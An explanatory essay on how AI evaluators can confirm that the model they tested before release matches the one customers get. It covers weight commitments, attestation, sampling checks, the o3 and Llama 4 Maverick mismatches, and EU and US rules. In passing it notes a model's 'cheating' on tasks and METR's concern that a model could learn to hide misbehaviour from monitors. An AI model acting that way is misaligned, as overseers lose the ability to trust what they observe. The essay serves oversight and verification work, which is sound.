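None of these methods automatically covers a separate safety classifier. If a classifier blocks a request before it reaches the main model, the main model produces no answer to verify. A developer could also attest the classifier or include it in the commitment, and an evaluator who measures refusals should ask for that.

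### A commitment before testing and a check after release

Suppose a developer gives an evaluator early access to a model in March and releases it in May. On March 1, before testing begins, the developer computes the root of a hash tree for the weights, combines it with a random number to make the commitment *c*, and sends *c* to the evaluator. It also sends a separate commitment to the system prompt and default settings. The evaluator publishes both commitments the same day, so neither side can alter them later.

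Over the next two weeks, the evaluator sends 2,000 requests and finds that the model gives dangerous help in 3% of its answers. The evaluator saves every request and response, along with the seeds, which the developer has agreed to share.

After the release in May, an inspector goes to the developer's data center and hashes the weights on a server that is handling customers' requests. The developer reveals the random number, and the inspector recomputes *c*. If the result matches the original, that server has the committed file. The evaluator still doesn't know whether the March answers came from the same file, or whether the other servers use it.

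To check the March answers, the inspector picks 50 of the saved responses and runs Token-DiFR on them with the committed weights. If the developer had shown the evaluator a more cautious model, many tokens would have large gaps. This check matters because a commitment alone doesn't stop a developer from committing to one model and serving another at the test endpoint.

To check the live service, the evaluator sends ordinary-looking requests from several accounts. After the answers arrive, it picks 50 at random and asks the developer to prove that they came from the committed weights. It waits until then because a developer that knew in advance which answers it had to prove could send only those requests to the committed model. If 10% of requests went to another model, there would be only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that all 50 answers came from the committed weights. With attestation, the evaluator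 could instead check the server's signed statement for every request.

A mismatch in May wouldn't necessarily mean the developer had cheated, because it might have quantized the model for release. In that case, it can show the inspector the original file, which should match *c*, and the inspector can run the conversion program on that file to see whether it produces the one in service. If both checks pass, the evaluator would know that customers are using a quantized copy of the tested model, and could repeat part of the test to see whether the 3% still holds.

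The developer might also have continued training after March. The hash can't show whether the change was small or large, so the evaluator would have to treat the 3% as a result for an earlier checkpoint and test the released model again. If the developer commits to several checkpoints, the evaluator should test each one or reject the commitments. Otherwise the developer could commit to five, let the evaluator test the safest, and later open the commitment for whichever one it had released.

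## How can evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one released?

Governments and nonprofits test some AI models before release, while the developer can still fix any problems they find. But developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so an evaluator who starts weeks earlier usually tests a checkpoint, accessed through a private endpoint and sometimes given a temporary name. UK AISI, for example, tested "Opus 4.5 Preview," a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Customers may get different weights from the ones the evaluator tested.

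The safeguards usually differ too, often for good reason. An evaluator measuring how much a model could help someone build a weapon has to turn off the filters that would block its answers. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer built-in refusals. METR also saw the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from customers.

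If the weights match, test results about what the model can do also apply to the released version, but results about what it refuses to do apply only if the filters, system prompt and settings match too.

### Which versions did evaluators get?

Most reports describe the version tested in only a few words. The descriptions below come from METR, OpenAI's system cards, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The last study used a checkpoint that Anthropic had given to UK AISI.

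| Model | Who tested it | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, received a week before release |
| o3, April 2025 | METR, according to OpenAI | Earlier checkpoints, over 15 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | An early checkpoint, then one that OpenAI called final |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | UK AISI, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* | Two checkpoints |
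| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | UK AISI | A pre-release snapshot |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | SecureBio, according to OpenAI | Two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, with biology filters off |

A phrase like "an earlier checkpoint" doesn't identify a set of weights or show how much training came afterwards. Readers also miss it. One commentator assumed that METR had tested the final version of OpenAI's o1, and METR had to explain that it had tested an earlier checkpoint, even though this was already in the system card.

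UK AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview used the older of two checkpoints. The newer one became the first model to solve both of UK AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks that a model has to break into) from start to finish. A reference to UK AISI's results on "Mythos Preview" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the checkpoint.

METR kept an unusually clear record of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI gave it an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and said METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

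METR collected its main results after the warning, but parts of the report still rest on the early checkpoint. These include 11 of the 31 reasoning transcripts from one set of research tasks, and three of the five attempts at each of two long programming projects. METR labels them, so readers can discount them. The report doesn't specify whether the bug was in the model's weights or in the software that served the model.

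OpenAI called the model "final", but METR had no independent way to check this. METR asked OpenAI for a list of assurances, including that the company hadn't suppressed the model's capabilities, and said it had not verified the answers. Its published summary of the answers includes no assurance that customers would get the same weights. The same gap affects GPT-5.6 Sol. METR published its results for that model on June 26, 2026, 13 days before the date on OpenAI's system card, and they don't cover the different version OpenAI put into ChatGPT under the same name in August.

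Even if the tested and released models have identical weights, METR's estimate might not reflect how the product performs. Using its own agent software, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. When METR ran the model in OpenAI's Codex software instead, its preliminary estimate was under an hour. METR suspects that Codex suits different kinds of work.

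Summaries can also mix versions. In reporting SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gives the strongest configuration's score on each benchmark, such as 53.5% on a virology test, but doesn't always say which version achieved it. OpenAI's own score on what seems to be the same test was 55.5%. With 350 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the two results agree within sampling error. They would probably also have agreed if OpenAI had released a slightly different checkpoint.

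Safeguards can change even more than weights during testing, because part of the purpose of testing is to fix them. Four private organizations began looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in GPT-5.6 on June 3, and OpenAI spent more than a month improving its filters in response. In OpenAI's internal testing, its best automated jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of cybersecurity tasks before one round of fixes and on none afterwards. UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds with OpenAI and in each round found jailbreaks that worked across many cyber tasks, often within hours. Before launch, OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected that more testing would find similar ones.

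A jailbreak test from early June therefore measures the strength of filters that most customers never encountered. UK AISI's prediction is more useful than any single success rate for judging the released product, because the prediction doesn't depend on one version of the filters.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation to help present its new model, o3. The foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

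OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and confirmed that it wasn't the version ARC Prize had tested. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave scores for the released model on the same 100 private puzzles:

| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| December preview | Low compute | 76% |
| December preview | High compute | 88% |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
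| Released o3 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3 | High reasoning effort | No valid score |

At medium effort, the model answered 93 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%. At high effort, it answered just 37 puzzles, with 82% accuracy, and ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard because too many answers were missing. The model tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so 82% was probably higher than its accuracy would have been on the full set. Depending on the 63 missing answers, the full score could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The retest therefore doesn't show how well the released model could have done with as much thinking as the preview.

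ARC Prize listed five differences between the o3 preview and the released o3, based largely on what OpenAI had told it. The released o3 was a different model, and it could process images while the preview handled only text. It had less computing power available for each answer. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but didn't train the released model directly on that dataset, though the released model had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles indirectly.

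Any of these could have lowered the score, and it's impossible to tell from the published results which ones did. Less computing would be a change to the settings, whereas different training would change the weights. OpenAI was open about the mismatch once the model came out, but it had called both versions "o3". Anyone who remembered the December result would have expected the released model to score 76% or 88%, but it scored 41% or 53%.

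### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, which put Maverick second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena is a public leaderboard where visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings.

The version of Llama 4 Maverick scored on LMArena was different from the one people could download. LMArena listed it as `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, and Meta called it an experimental chat version in its announcement. A footnote described it as "optimized for conversationality." Users who compared the two versions noticed that the one on the leaderboard wrote much longer answers and used many more emojis, which voters may have liked.

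Meta said it experimented with many custom variants and that this one was a chat-optimized version that also did well on LMArena. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumor that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He attributed complaints about uneven quality to hosts whose software did not yet run the new models properly.

LMArena responded that Meta's interpretation of its policy didn't match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could judge the answers for themselves, and changed its rules. It then added the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd.

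Meta's disclosure was accurate but easy to miss, and the advertised score was for a model that customers couldn't get. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 27 equally good variants each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Evaluators should therefore ask how many versions a developer tested, as well as which one it released.

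### What would each kind of access have caught?

An evaluator has six ways to look for a mismatch, listed here roughly in order of how much access they require:

| Option | o3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Take the developer's word | Revealed the mismatch on release day | Revealed it only to people who noticed the label or the footnote |
| Require notice of changes by contract | Could have warned ARC Prize before the release | Could have warned LMArena before Meta advertised the score |
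| Retest after release | Found much lower scores within six days | Found the drop from 2nd to 32nd place within about a week |
| Compare with samples saved during testing | Would have shown a difference, but not its cause | Would have shown it quickly from answer length and emojis |
| Inspect on site | Would have shown different weights and computing limits | Would have shown that the leaderboard model didn't match the public files |
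| Use a commitment with attestation | Would have shown different weights without a visit | Would have shown the same once Meta published the files |

A developer's statement that two versions differ is much better evidence than a statement that they match. Evaluators can make either statement more useful by adding the checkpoint's date and whether training continued afterwards. They can also print it next to the main result, since a footnote wasn't enough for Llama 4.

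A contract can make such statements mandatory. It should require the developer to report any change to the weights, filters or default settings between the test and the release, and let the evaluator publish that the versions differ. Evaluators can't take the right to publish for granted. Under METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change any conclusions after the review. But it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

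Governments have negotiated some of this access. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* describes agreements from May 2026 that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, test models before release and again after deployment, so it can compare the two sets of results. Because this access is voluntary, a company can withhold it. In September 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. UK AISI could still test the model later, but it would have no earlier results of its own for comparison.

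Retesting measured the size of both mismatches, and it can be cheap. ARC Prize paid $2.52 per puzzle to run the released o3 at medium effort on the harder ARC-AGI-2, or about $300 for 120 puzzles. Retesting works best for large differences. The fall from 76% to 41% on 100 puzzles is more than five times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A fall from 76% to 71% could easily be due to chance.

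METR's measurements are noisier. Its 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. Comparing two versions on the same tasks would be more precise than this range suggests, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. But a different scoring rule could change the result far more than a change to the weights would. METR estimated 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. An evaluator who retests a model therefore has to apply the same rule both times.

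Samples saved during testing are better for detecting small changes. The evaluator collects them before the private endpoint closes and later uses a two-sample test to compare them with the released model's answers. The prompts should be harmless so that they don't trigger a filter, because evaluators may have tested without the filters that customers get. The evaluator should also save a separate set of samples for every checkpoint, which would have meant at least two sets for METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

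Rerunning the test prompts on the released model would have worked especially well for Llama 4, because once LMArena had published its comparisons, anyone could download the released weights and compare the answers. It would have been less informative for o3. Giving a model less time to think also changes its answers, so a mismatch wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had changed the weights.

An inspector at the developer's data center could confirm this by comparing the released model's weights with the tested file and checking the settings. Similarly, before approving a new drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may visit the factory to check that the manufacturing process matches the application and that the submitted data are genuine. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) cites the FDA's guide to its inspections. The comparison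 is imperfect because an AI developer can replace a model minutes after the inspector leaves, while a drug company can't change every pill already sold overnight.

A commitment with attestation would extend the check beyond the day of the visit. If OpenAI had published a commitment to the preview's weights in December, attestation from the servers running o3 in April would have shown that the weights were different. If OpenAI had also committed to the computing limits, ARC Prize could have seen that both had changed. But this would not have shown that the score had fallen to 41% or 53%, so an evaluator who finds a mismatch still has to retest the model to learn whether it matters.

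### What does the law require?

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe how they tested the model and what they found. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk," to evaluate them and look for ways to make them misbehave.

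Article 92 of the Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models with fines since August 2, 2026. It could use Article 92 to compare a released model with the developer's test records, but the Act doesn't require it to do so routinely.

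The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU rules. Developers who sign it must update their documentation when a model changes and keep earlier editions until ten years after the model's release. The documentation form has fields for the names of the public versions it covers and, "where available," evidence of the model's authenticity. The form's examples of such evidence are a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, and the endpoint's address if it offers the model as a service.

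Of these rules, this one comes closest to solving the problem, but an address doesn't identify a closed model, because many different models could be served from it. A hash would be as easy to compute for a closed model as for an open one, and the developer could give it to the AI Office without publishing it.

Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, a developer must update its risk report if, for example, further training undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. It must generally arrange independent evaluations before release, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. After release, it must give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with earlier test results could use that access to look for differences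 between the tested and released models.

But the code would not have helped much with Llama 4, because Meta declined to sign it. Signing is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as the same model after its developer trains it further. An evaluator's result may therefore apply to only one of several sets of weights that legally count as the same model.

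California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

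The law doesn't define "substantially modified," but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. A developer could therefore set a high threshold and leave several smaller updates unreported. The law also doesn't require developers to specify in the report which checkpoint outside evaluators tested. A company could truthfully write that METR had evaluated its new model even if METR had received weights from a month earlier.

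SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That could cover a company that knowingly presented a safer checkpoint's results as those of the released model. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect a company that made an honest mistake. ARC-AGI scores and chatbot rankings have little to do with catastrophic risk, so neither of the 2025 cases would likely break this rule.

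New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version closely follows California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. The version legislators originally passed was more useful for evaluators in one respect, because it would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them.

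None of these laws requires a developer to show that the weights it tested match the weights it released. They require developers to run tests, describe them and, in some cases, let outsiders test too, but the public still has to trust that the tested model is the one released. A regulator could close much of this gap by requesting a hash of each version that evaluators tested and each version that customers can use. It would still need a way to check which version was running.

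### Auditing proposals and developers' objections

Several proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more access than these laws do. In January, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. It proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from fixed-length audits with limited access to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

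An auditor who visits once can confirm that a particular file was in use that day, but detecting a swap a month later requires continuing access or evidence that the developer's machines produce automatically.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* focuses instead on what happens inside the company. METR wants developers to work with it to produce and share evidence about safety incidents, how they monitor internal AI agents, and how much AI is speeding up their research. It carried out risk assessment exercises in early 2026 and again from August to October. Developers may use a model internally before customers can, so testing only the released version could come too late for some of the risks METR worries about.

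METR also found it reassuring that some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse problems. If a later model misbehaved less, it might have improved or it might have learned to hide its behavior from OpenAI's monitors. Ordinary tests before release couldn't show which had happened, so evaluators would need access to OpenAI's internal systems. Matching the tested weights to the released ones wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about how training produced those weights.

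Developers' strongest objection is that each additional person or machine with access to the weights creates another possible way to steal them. OpenAI protects its weights with access controls, monitoring and limits on what data can leave its systems. It also keeps part of its internal safeguards report secret because attackers could use the details. METR agrees that developers should be able to share technical information privately and check reports for accidental disclosures.

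This is a good reason not to give evaluators the weights, but a weak one for refusing a hash, which reveals nothing useful to a thief. A private test endpoint carries some risk, especially if its filters are off, but OpenAI and Anthropic already accept that risk when they give outsiders early access. UK AISI even saw the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies.

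The other objection is that repeating a full evaluation after every update would take too much staff time and, above all, delay releases. METR spent about two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 15 days on o3. If a developer had to wait two weeks after each update, a model updated monthly would be under evaluation about half the time. Evaluators also have limited staff. METR lists 12 evaluation reports produced with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, an average of fewer than four a year, and it doesn't accept payment for this work.

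A full evaluation of every update is therefore unrealistic, but most updates don't need one. The evaluator could first compare a few thousand saved answers with new ones, which takes hours and costs very little. If the developer reports new weights or the answers have changed noticeably, the evaluator can repeat the tests most likely to be affected, which would be different for a new image encoder than for a new biology filter.

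Developers can reduce the burden further by finishing the model earlier. When METR learned on November 12 that a bug might have affected its final checkpoint, it had to repeat work with its preliminary report due within days. A fixed period between the last change to the weights and the release would give evaluators time to test the version customers will get. This would slow releases somewhat and require an exception for urgent security fixes, but the developer could report results for the released model in its system card without explaining which earlier checkpoint each one came from.
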